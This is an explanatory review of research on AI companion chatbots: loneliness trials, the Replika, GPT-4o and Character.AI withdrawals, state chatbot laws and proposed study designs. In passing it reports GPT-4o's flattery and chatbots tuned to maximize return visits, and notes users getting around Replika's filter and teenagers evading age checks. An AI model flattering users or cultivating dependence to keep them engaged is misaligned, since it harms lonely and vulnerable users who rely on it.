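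A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia recorded what people did after their assignment ended. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three groups for two weeks. One group texted daily with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another texted with a fellow student they didn't know, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

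Loneliness fell by around 9 percent among students who texted each other and by about 2 percent in the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain why it failed to reduce loneliness. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students showed far less empathy toward the chatbot than toward each other.

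Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human partners had an advantage because they had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

Students could keep using the same chat rooms for a week after the trial. The share who did so was more than twice as high among the human pairs as in the chatbot group, according to Metko, who writes for the newsletter BrainPost. A third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details, while very few of those assigned to the chatbot, Sam, kept talking to it. By contrast, the trial by Kirk and her coauthors found a rise in the intention to use AI for company.

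This is the best behavioral evidence that two weeks of friendly AI conversation is not enough to create lasting demand, but it has limits. A student who came to enjoy these conversations could have moved to ChatGPT, which would look the same as quitting. A human partner can draw the other person back by messaging first, while many chatbots wait for the user to write. The researchers designed Sam to be supportive, not to maximize return visits. Chai's chatbots, which its developers did tune for return visits, kept far more users over a month.

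### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Experiments lasting two or four weeks may be too short for attachment to develop. In *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University say that unhealthy attachments can build gradually, and that researchers have little access to the private conversations where this happens. Longer studies exist, but their participants chose how much to use AI.

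Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a year. They surveyed the participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, so they could check whether loneliness came before chatbot use or after it.

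Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation, which the survey measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Neither measure showed a link in both directions, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. An event such as a breakup or a move to a new city could also lead someone to chat more now and feel isolated later.

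If both effects are real, they form a loop: loneliness leads to chatbot use, which leads to more loneliness. The product would then increase the want it serves, like the man in Galbraith's story who breeds the demons that torment him. The French trial, which used random assignment, supports the step from chatbot use to loneliness. The evidence for the step from loneliness to chatbot use comes from surveys, although that step is also more obvious.

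In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these users, 237 also shared their chats. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using the service. Users who gave that reason reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider for those who used the service intensively or confided in it more. But heavy use in general went with higher well-being, so time spent is a poor guide to whether a companion is bad for someone.

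Users' stated reasons are also a poor guide to how they use the chatbot. Only 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason, yet 51 percent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who shared their chats, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some people probably came for entertainment and found a companion, which would be one way the product creates demand. Others may have been acting out a story in which a character was a friend.

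News coverage made the study sound more conclusive than it is. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". But the study measured well-being only once, so it can't show that anyone's loneliness changed. The adoption account, in which people confide in a chatbot because they are already unhappy, would explain the same pattern equally well. People who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively. Zhang and colleagues say this is consistent with a reinforcing cycle, but it is equally consistent with less enthusiastic users having quit.

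Existing users may also carry their attachment from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of it had moved significantly closer to their view of their own companion. This suggests that much of the relationship comes from the user and doesn't depend on one company's design. Users may have wanted such a relationship before they tried any chatbot, or they may have learned to want it from their first companion. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the study with people who had never had an AI companion.

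### Relief that wears off

Other experiments have found that companions do relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. People also got more relief than they had expected. In another study, participants used a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, adds that the effect was stronger for lonelier people but temporary unless they kept using the companion.

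These results can look like a flat contradiction of the French trial. Much of the conflict disappears once the experiments are lined up by what they compared AI with and when they measured loneliness:

| Experiment | AI compared with | When measured | Loneliness with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Watching YouTube | Right after use | Lower |
| UBC Psychology | A one-sentence journal | After two weeks | About the same |
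| UBC Psychology | Texting a fellow student | After two weeks | Higher |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder chatbot | After four weeks | About the same |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | After four weeks | Higher |

An AI companion can reduce loneliness every evening without reducing it over the month. Suppose a man's loneliness is 50 out of 100 before he chats, drops to 40 afterward and returns to 50 by the next evening. An experiment that measures him right after each session will show relief every time, but one that compares the first evening with the last will show none. If he also skips dinner with a friend to chat, his loneliness before each session may rise to 52. The first experiment would still show relief, while the second would show a small increase in loneliness.

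Temporary relief also gives him a reason to come back every day. He wanted company before the app existed, so coming back daily doesn't make his demand created or compulsive. It is still latent demand, and would count as created only if the chats themselves made him lonelier.

AI companions may also have lasting benefits for people the trials mostly left out. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. That decline alone is weak evidence, because people often join such programs when they are loneliest and might have improved anyway. Still, a housebound widow has less time with friends to lose than a typical French adult or a student on a busy campus. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC Psychology that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such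 as elderly adults.

### Is it an addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether to use the term "AI addiction". A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the 12 studies it covered do not establish a behavioral addiction. The sceptics have a good case, because no trial of AI companions has recorded failed attempts to stop or followed people for a year, the period that a diagnosis of gambling disorder covers. People who are only enthusiastic can also score as dependent on questionnaires that use the language of addiction.

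Other findings, however, resemble parts of addiction. Researchers commonly look for salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels bad). The sadness that Kirk and her coauthors measured in the last week resembles a mild form of withdrawal. The fading enjoyment is a little like tolerance, although participants in the trial could not respond by using the AI more.

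Kirk and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with drugs and gambling. A larger dose of those usually means stronger dependence, but the warmest chatbot put their participants off. Severe addiction also involves harm, and they found no clear harm. They think displacement, in which chatting crowds out healthier activities, may describe their results better. The extra dinners alone in the French trial fit that description. A person can lose evenings with friends without ever trying to stop chatting, so displacement could do widespread damage even if AI addiction turned out not to exist.

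The lack of an established disorder doesn't rule out compulsive demand. The man who decided to quit Kindroid and couldn't may be an example.

Trials of this size would also miss severe cases if they are rare, as a company's launch test can. If heightened emotional attachment were as rare as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, the 1,996 people who talked to the steered chatbots would have included about three cases, too few to noticeably change any average. Most of the 23 percent whose wanting rose as their liking fell had something much milder.

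## What happens when an AI product is withdrawn or changed

Most trials of companion-like AI give a chatbot to people who might never have looked for one. Taking AI away from people who already use it shows what their use had replaced and whether they stop wanting it, as Norway's slot machine ban did for gambling. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao, who led one such experiment, says her team wanted to study sustained use instead of people's first weeks with a chatbot because AI assistants were already so common.

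### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Those who complied earned $80 for the long break or $5.71 for the short one.

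Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4 percent of these people, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection came up in only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected.

Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The fourteen-day group also felt better supported and met more people in person. The average difference in time spent socializing over the whole break could be due to chance, but the difference grew as the days passed. Working hours, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

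Zhao and her coauthors think that AI replaces small exchanges between people. Someone who would once have asked a relative for a recipe asks ChatGPT instead and misses the conversation. During the break, some participants went back to asking family and colleagues, so this part of their AI use was displaced demand. But in the fourteen-day group's written answers, 41.5 percent described better social interactions and 42.3 percent described little or no change.

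The effect is also small, a third of the minimum the study was designed to detect (0.30 standard deviations). Studies with too few participants to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate it when they do find one. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the fourteen-day group (14 percent), but an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants also knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better for it.

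Anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week was ineligible. This rule probably excluded many of the people most attached to a chatbot, so the absence of a drop in mood is weak evidence of how they would cope without AI.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day. Habit in Becker and Murphy's sense doesn't explain this well. If the effect of past use fades as quickly as it did for social media, habit levels off within about two months, so a three-year-old account should produce no stronger habit than a six-month-old one, while heavier daily use should produce a stronger one. A slower change would fit better, such as people getting out of the practice of asking each other for help. Early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

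### Did use stay lower after the break?

If AI use is partly habit, it should stay lower for a while after a break, as social media use did after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to cut back. Zhao and her coauthors checked two weeks after participants were free to use AI again. The differences between the fourteen-day and one-day groups, in standard deviations, were:

| Measure | Difference | p-value |
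|---|---|---|
| Time using AI, self-reported | −0.43 | below 0.001 |
| Intensity of AI use, self-reported | −0.28 | 0.001 |
| Problematic use, self-reported | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Time on ChatGPT, from account data | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Messages to ChatGPT, from account data | −0.04 | 0.86 |

People said they were using AI much less, but their account data showed no clear difference. These data are too noisy to prove them wrong. Only 326 people shared them, and a p-value of 0.80 implies a 95 percent range of roughly −1.0 to 0.8 for time on ChatGPT, which includes a fall as large as the one people reported. The message counts are less noisy and suggest a smaller fall, or none. Some participants, having been paid to abstain for two weeks, may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI assistants are habit-forming.

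The reduction in loneliness outlasted the break. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the fourteen-day group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The gap may not have grown from the earlier 0.10, since only 442 people answered the later survey and the researchers analyzed it differently. But if AI use had largely returned to normal, something other than avoiding AI must have kept loneliness down, perhaps participants' renewed contact with other people.

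### Replika removes erotic role-play

Companies have also withdrawn AI products from people who were much more attached to them. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Under this pressure, Luka removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to the old version.

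In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit forums from before and after the change. Posts per day quadrupled, from 93 to 374. Posts containing words related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal is very likely the cause.

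The posts show that some people were badly upset, but not how many. They came from 3,784 accounts, about 0.15 percent of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and his coauthors report for the app, and unhappy customers have more reason to post. Automatic labeling also adds some error. When the researchers read 100 posts their software had classified as sad, 65 were explicitly sad and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

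De Freitas and his coauthors also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app or car as by losing Replika. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities of Replika fans, so casual users would probably give lower ratings.

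*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later version of the research that also covers ChatGPT. The team analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the thirty days before and after each product changed. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika, and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about 25 percent of Replika posts were already negative before the change, so the size of Replika's increase seems to depend on the method.

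### GPT-4o disappears twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. After protests, the company brought it back for paying customers. From September, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

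Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, analyzed 1,482 of their posts. It found that people described the loss much as they would the death of a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Wu later collected 61,846 posts made through March 2026. Some users valued the relationship they had built over months, while others argued that the replacement was inadequate or that OpenAI had handled the change badly.

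Comments from the days after the August switch show the same mixture. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user writes "I cried all morning", while an English-speaking user complains that the new model struggles with reasoning. The second user lost a tool that worked better for them, and might have been equally annoyed if an update had made a spreadsheet program worse.

Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint clinically and, as its title indicates, did not find that the newer models were less empathic. If so, people may have missed GPT-4o's familiar manner, or its flattery, which OpenAI had already had to reduce after the April 2025 update. A model can express as much sympathy as before while agreeing with the user less often, so users may have noticed a real change and mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

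### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This should be the most informative of the three withdrawals because it removed the main activity for a whole age group and did not change adults' access. Researchers with access to the company's records could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban.

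*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that anyone can get around the ban by signing up with a false age, and that young people reportedly still get in. If many teenagers changed their stated birthdays, the number of registered minors would fall by more than the number who actually left.

The available evidence on the ban is what users wrote about it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a teenager who said an app had helped with their mental health "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others wanted companies to block sexual content but keep allowing supportive conversations. These users describe losing something they valued, and the sudden removal may have harmed some of them.

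Other teenagers left Character.AI by choice before the ban. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines their Reddit posts. They most often wanted to cut back because they increasingly felt that the app had harmed their lives. Some asked strangers for help stopping, which is close to the definition of compulsive demand. Others drifted away after making new friends. They may have wanted company before they used the app, and they lost interest in the app once friends provided that company.

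Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't show what happened to demand for its app. The company filed on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It has since chosen a buyer that would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and its 21 million user accounts, subject to a court hearing, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. Accounts and active users are different measures, so comparing the 21 million accounts with the 28 million active users that De Freitas and his coauthors gave in 2024 wouldn't show how many people had left. The company also faced lawsuits and government investigations, so even a real decline in users could have had causes other than weaker demand.

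### Rivals, friends or nothing

Unlike the research on Norway's slot machine players, none of the research on the Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI withdrawals followed individual users to see whether they moved to a rival product, spent more time with people or stopped using such products. There is only scattered evidence of where they went.

When a product is withdrawn or changed, some users look for substitutes or ways to keep what they had. Fortune reports that some GPT-4o users set up their own version through OpenAI's developer interface. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, reports that members discuss how to transfer a companion to a newer model and that some say they have succeeded. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments,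 finds that users write instructions to keep a companion's behavior stable when the underlying model changes. Replika users looked for ways around the app's filter.

People who go to this much trouble clearly still want a companion. Their effort, like that of bettors who drive across a state border, suggests that the desire is strong but doesn't show where it came from. Someone might have longed for a partner for years before trying ChatGPT, or might have learned to want this particular one.

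Other people said they could not switch models. One member of the Reddit community thought it "almost impossible" to transfer a companion to GPT-5. That may change with time, since Hwang and colleagues found that companion users warmed considerably to a generic chatbot within three weeks.

There are fewer signs that people stopped using these products. Some teenagers wrote that they had quit Character.AI when its filters became too strict, one because "even hugs started getting blocked". Refund requests suggest that some Replika subscribers meant to leave, but they could have kept using the free version.

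Posts underrepresent people who lost interest in a chatbot after it changed, because they have little reason to write about it under #keep4o. The number of posts could therefore stay high even if most former users had lost interest. The companies have better information. After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to look at how many people were using it before deciding when to retire it, according to Fortune. Luka could count how many of the users who were allowed to restore the old Replika did so, and how many of them were still using it a few months later.

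### Why distress is weak evidence of compulsion

The grief over GPT-4o does not prove that its users were addicted, because people suffer when they lose anything they care about, as well as when they give up an addiction. The Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their AI companion, and few people would call grief for a pet a symptom of compulsive demand.

Users' distress when a product is withdrawn is weak evidence that they used it compulsively. Suppose a companion app with 1,000 users shuts down, and 100 of them had been trying and failing to cut down while the other 900 were content. If 80 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second are upset, that makes 80 + 630 = 710 upset people. Only 80 of them, or 11 percent, were compulsive users, compared with 10 percent of all users. Distress would be informative only if contented users rarely felt it, and the surveys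 of Replika users suggest that many would.

Suppose someone asks the 710 again two months later. Half of the upset compulsive users and a tenth of the upset contented ones say they are glad the app is gone. That makes 40 + 63 = 103 people, of whom 39 percent had been compulsive users. In this example, relief is much better evidence of compulsive use than distress is, though still far from perfect.

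Relief is different from recovery. A widower may be cheerful again after two years and still wish his wife were alive, and a former GPT-4o user may stop crying and still want the model back. Researchers would need to ask whether people would choose to have the product again, as well as how they feel. Other observations would help too:

| Observation | If use was compulsive | If people lost something they valued |
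|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | They had tried to cut down and failed | They were content with how much they used it |
| Two months later | Many are relieved that it is gone | They may feel better but still wish they had it |
| If the product returns | They refuse to reinstall it, or go back despite having decided not to | They go back as they had planned and are glad of it |
| If offered a block on the product | Many accept | Most decline |

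The third row needs a record of what people intended. A company that sees only that someone reinstalled an app can't tell whether they were happy to return or had relapsed. Refusing to reinstall is more informative, but the person may have found a better product, so researchers would need to know what they use now.

If chatbot habits fade as fast as the social media habits that Allcott and colleagues measured, the effect of past use falls by 70 percent every three weeks. After six weeks, 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) would remain. Wants that last well beyond six weeks are less likely to come from habit alone. De Freitas and his coauthors examined thirty days of posts, and Zhao and colleagues followed up two weeks after the break, so neither study ran long enough to test this.

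An offer to restore the old product cannot by itself separate the two explanations, because it would comfort a person who craves the chatbot as much as one who simply loves it. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, about 160 users of companion apps imagined that an update had made their companion cold. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if the company let users go back to the original. Such an offer is therefore useful for a company that wants to spare its users distress.

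Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring relief. Two weeks after the break, people who had gone without AI for fourteen days felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Some may have found that they managed well without AI. But the participants had agreed to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week and mostly used ChatGPT as a tool, so we can't assume the result applies to someone who considers a chatbot her husband.

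One such person is Abbey, a 45-year-old mother described in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. She considers herself married to Lucian, a companion she runs on ChatGPT, and is working with a therapist to cut her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. A user like her, who values the relationship but wants less of it, could grieve when a company withdraws the product and feel relieved a few months later, so researchers should ask about both reactions.

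The evidence so far doesn't justify calling the grief an addiction. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* that the review of 12 studies found neither an established addiction to AI nor proof of attachment in the strict psychological sense. For most people who mourned Replika or GPT-4o, losing something they valued is the simpler explanation, because it doesn't require a history of failed attempts to stop. The teenagers who asked Reddit for help quitting had such a history, or were close to one, so compulsion better explains their behavior.

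## The data that would show created demand

No study has yet compared people with and without an AI companion for long enough, and asked them the right questions, to show whether the product creates compulsive demand. The trial of warm and cold chatbots lasted a month and gave every participant a chatbot. The study of a two-week break from ChatGPT excluded many of the people most attached to it. To find out, researchers need to follow users and a comparison group for about a year, record what people use instead of the product, and ask whether they have tried to cut down.

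### Why a level doesn't answer the question

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figure for users doesn't show how much of that attachment ChatGPT created. It would be the same if those users would otherwise have been just as attached to an online game, in which case ChatGPT created none of the attachment, or to nothing, in which case it created all of it.

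A second figure a year later wouldn't by itself show whether ChatGPT creates the demand it serves. If 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are attached to ChatGPT and 400 million casual users then join, the rate falls from 0.15 to 0.10 percent even though all 1.2 million are still attached.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI explains that its software can't find most real cases without some false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are truly attached, and the software catches 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 others. It reports 1,500 cases, or 0.15 percent. If an update makes it wrongly flag 1,700 people, the figure rises to 0.25 percent with no new cases. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, and it doesn't appear to have published a later figure.

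A change over time doesn't show created demand without a comparison group. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of consumer requests to ChatGPT. People may have learned to ask it about their personal lives, which would be created demand. But the people who joined later may have had more personal questions to begin with. The number of work requests could also have grown while their share fell. If total requests doubled over the same period, work requests grew by about a quarter.

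### Laws that start on different dates

US states are starting to regulate companion chatbots on different dates, as they did with sports betting. Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve states with such laws in September 2026, with three of the laws in force and nine due to start in 2027 (*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). New York and California have since added second, stricter laws for minors. The dates for Oregon, Washington, Idaho and Nebraska come from WashU Law, and the date for Georgia comes from National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026).

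| Start date | State |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | New York (first law) |
| January 1, 2026 | California (first law) |
| Summer 2026 | Hawaii |
| January 1, 2027 | New York (second law), Oregon, Washington |
| July 1, 2027 | California (most of the second law), Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska |
| During 2027 | Colorado, Connecticut, Iowa, Rhode Island |

More dates may follow, since legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

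Unlike the betting laws, these laws restrict a product people already have. They can therefore show what happens when a company has to remove a feature, as Norway's ban on banknotes in slot machines did.

Many of the rules are too mild to show much about created demand. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states, including New York, that require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to software. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. The average companion user in the survey of British and American adults spent 5.5 hours a week with the chatbot, or 47 minutes a day, and would rarely see a three-hour reminder. If use didn't change after such a law, the most likely reason would be that the rule affected few users.

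California's second law, Adam's Law, should have a larger effect. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. From July 2027, companies that let under-18s use companion chatbots must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings. New York's second law takes effect six months earlier and bans a dozen features for minors, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

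A time limit reduces hours automatically, so a fall in hours under Adam's Law would be weak evidence of a fall in demand. Following teenagers past their eighteenth birthday, when the limits end, would be more informative. If 19-year-olds who spent two years under the limits use companions less than 19-year-olds in other states, then the extra exposure in the other states created some of the demand there. Both groups would need to come from the same school years, since chatbots will change over time.

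### Where the comparison between states could fail

The most serious risk is that companies change the product everywhere, as Luka did with Replika after Italy's order. If a company gave every American teenager the settings that California requires, use would fall equally in all states, and difference-in-differences would show no effect even if the true effect were large. Researchers therefore need to record which version people in each state received.

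Other events could also change use in the same states. On the day that California's governor signed Adam's Law, he signed another law against "addictive" social media features for under-16s, as Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If 14-year-olds used chatbots more afterward, they might simply have moved over from social media. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying 16- and 17-year-olds, whom only the chatbot law covers. They can also use slightly older people in the same state as a second comparison group. With invented figures for time spent on all companion chatbots:

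| Average minutes a day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, ages 16–17 | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| California, ages 18–19 | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| Other states, ages 16–17 | 38 | 41 | +3 |
| Other states, ages 18–19 | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The younger group's use fell relative to the older group's by 15 minutes in California and by 1 minute in other states, so the estimated effect of the law is −15 − (−1) = −14 minutes. Comparing the two age groups removes anything that affected both in California, such as a local news story about chatbots. It can't remove anything else that affected only Californian minors.

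The figures also have to include every company's chatbots. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on one app and then open another.

With sports betting, researchers could check whether diagnoses rose later in states that legalized it later. The same check would be much weaker for chatbots because most of the new chatbot laws start on one of two days.

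### Teenagers who get around the age check

Some teenagers will pass as adults or use a VPN, which makes a phone or computer appear to be somewhere else. This would make the groups being compared less distinct, much as bettors who crossed state borders did.

Suppose 1,000 Californian teenagers each chat for 40 minutes a day. After the law starts, 300 of them pass as adults and still chat for 40 minutes, while the other 700 cut back to 20. Average use falls by 14 minutes, or 35 percent, which is the correct intent-to-treat effect of the law. But the company's records would show minors' use falling by 65 percent, because the 300 evaders' minutes would now count as adult use. Researchers should therefore use a survey, rather than account data, to sort people by their true age and home address.

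How many people evade the checks will probably depend on whether they use the chatbot through an app or a web browser. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that an app will receive the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system. In a browser, companies will need other methods, which under draft rules could include estimating age from a face. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that moving a Google or Apple account to another jurisdiction is much harder than starting a VPN. So if evasion is hiding part of the law's effect, the measured effect should be smaller among teenagers who mostly used a browser before the law began.

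Where a company checks age only once, teenagers can also get around the check without a VPN by having an older friend or sibling pass it for them. A study should ask teenagers about this in a confidential survey, because company records would list these users as adults.

### Staged launches and holdout groups

Companies could provide better comparisons than legislators do. When a company releases a new feature in one country or to one group of customers first, the people still waiting form a comparison group. Facebook launched this way, spreading gradually through American colleges.

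The likely flaw is that companies choose where to launch first. They may pick places where interest is already growing, and people who pay for early access are probably keener than those who wait. Researchers can check whether use was growing at the same rate in both groups before the launch, but a new product has no earlier use. A company could easily solve the problem by randomizing the launch order.

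A holdout group is better still. The company keeps a random sample of users on the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. Because the sample is random, the company can't favor its keenest users when it assigns the new version. Chai's month-long comparison of two chatbots worked in a similar way.

However, a company that compares users with a holdout group sees only how much they use its own product. If users of the new version chat for 10 minutes more a day than the holdout group, the extra minutes might come from a rival chatbot. People in the holdout group might also leave for a rival that already has the feature. Researchers would need to record participants' use of other apps, with their permission, and ask how much time they spend with friends.

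Holdout groups also contain only people who already use the product, so they can test the effect of a feature but not the effect of access to the product. Researchers could test access by recruiting adults who have never used a companion app and giving a random half of them a free subscription. Many would never open it, so the intent-to-treat effect would be small. But the experiment would include people whom a survey of users misses.

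### A trial that switches people halfway

In the most useful study, a company would randomly assign new users to one of two versions of its product, and independent researchers would survey them. Before the study began, the researchers would ask users whether they wanted someone to talk to, what they currently used for companionship, and whether they had ever tried to use a similar product less. For six months, half would get a version trained to bring people back and half would get a version trained only to be helpful. Then everyone would get the helpful version for three months, the step that Chai's test lacked.

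Suppose the first group chats for 40 minutes a day and the second for 30. If the first group drops to 30 minutes right after the switch, the extra 10 minutes came from the appeal of the version they had. If they stay at 35 minutes for a while, past use has raised their later use. A gap that fades over several weeks suggests habit, as in the social media experiment, while one that lasts suggests that people learned a use for the chatbot or acquired a new taste.

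The switch could also make the gap between the groups understate habit, because people who have lost a warmer chatbot may find the replacement disappointing and use it less than people who never had the warmer one. To check for this, the researchers could move a random half of each original group to the engaging version instead, so that some people switch in each direction. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial if people in either group came to harm.

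The researchers should also survey people several times during each stage. A long trial with surveys only at the start and end could miss a problem that appeared in the second month and was gone by the sixth. Zhao and colleagues ran five surveys and registered their predictions for loneliness and emotional state in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favorable result later.

Each kind of demand would leave a different pattern:

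| Kind of demand | What people reported beforehand | Total use, including substitutes | After everyone gets the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | They already used a rival, a game or a forum, or talked to friends | Stays flat, because other use falls by as much | No gap in total use |
| Latent | They wanted company and had none | Rises quickly and levels off | The gap closes at once |
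| Created | They had no such want | Rises gradually with exposure | A gap remains, and fades if it came from habit |
| Compulsive | Any of these | May rise or stay flat | Some people still try to cut down and fail |

The patterns will be less clear in practice. Someone may not know that she wants company until an app offers it, as Steve Jobs's remark implies, and she would then look like a case of created demand. Asking people what they want before they use an app is still much better than asking afterward, when they may describe a new want as an old one.

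### What each outcome would prove

Hours of use are the weakest evidence of created demand, since people can use a product heavily without using it compulsively. Total hours also don't show how often people use it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Those who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. The length of a single session didn't differ significantly between the two groups. A study should therefore measure how often people use a chatbot as well as their total time on it.

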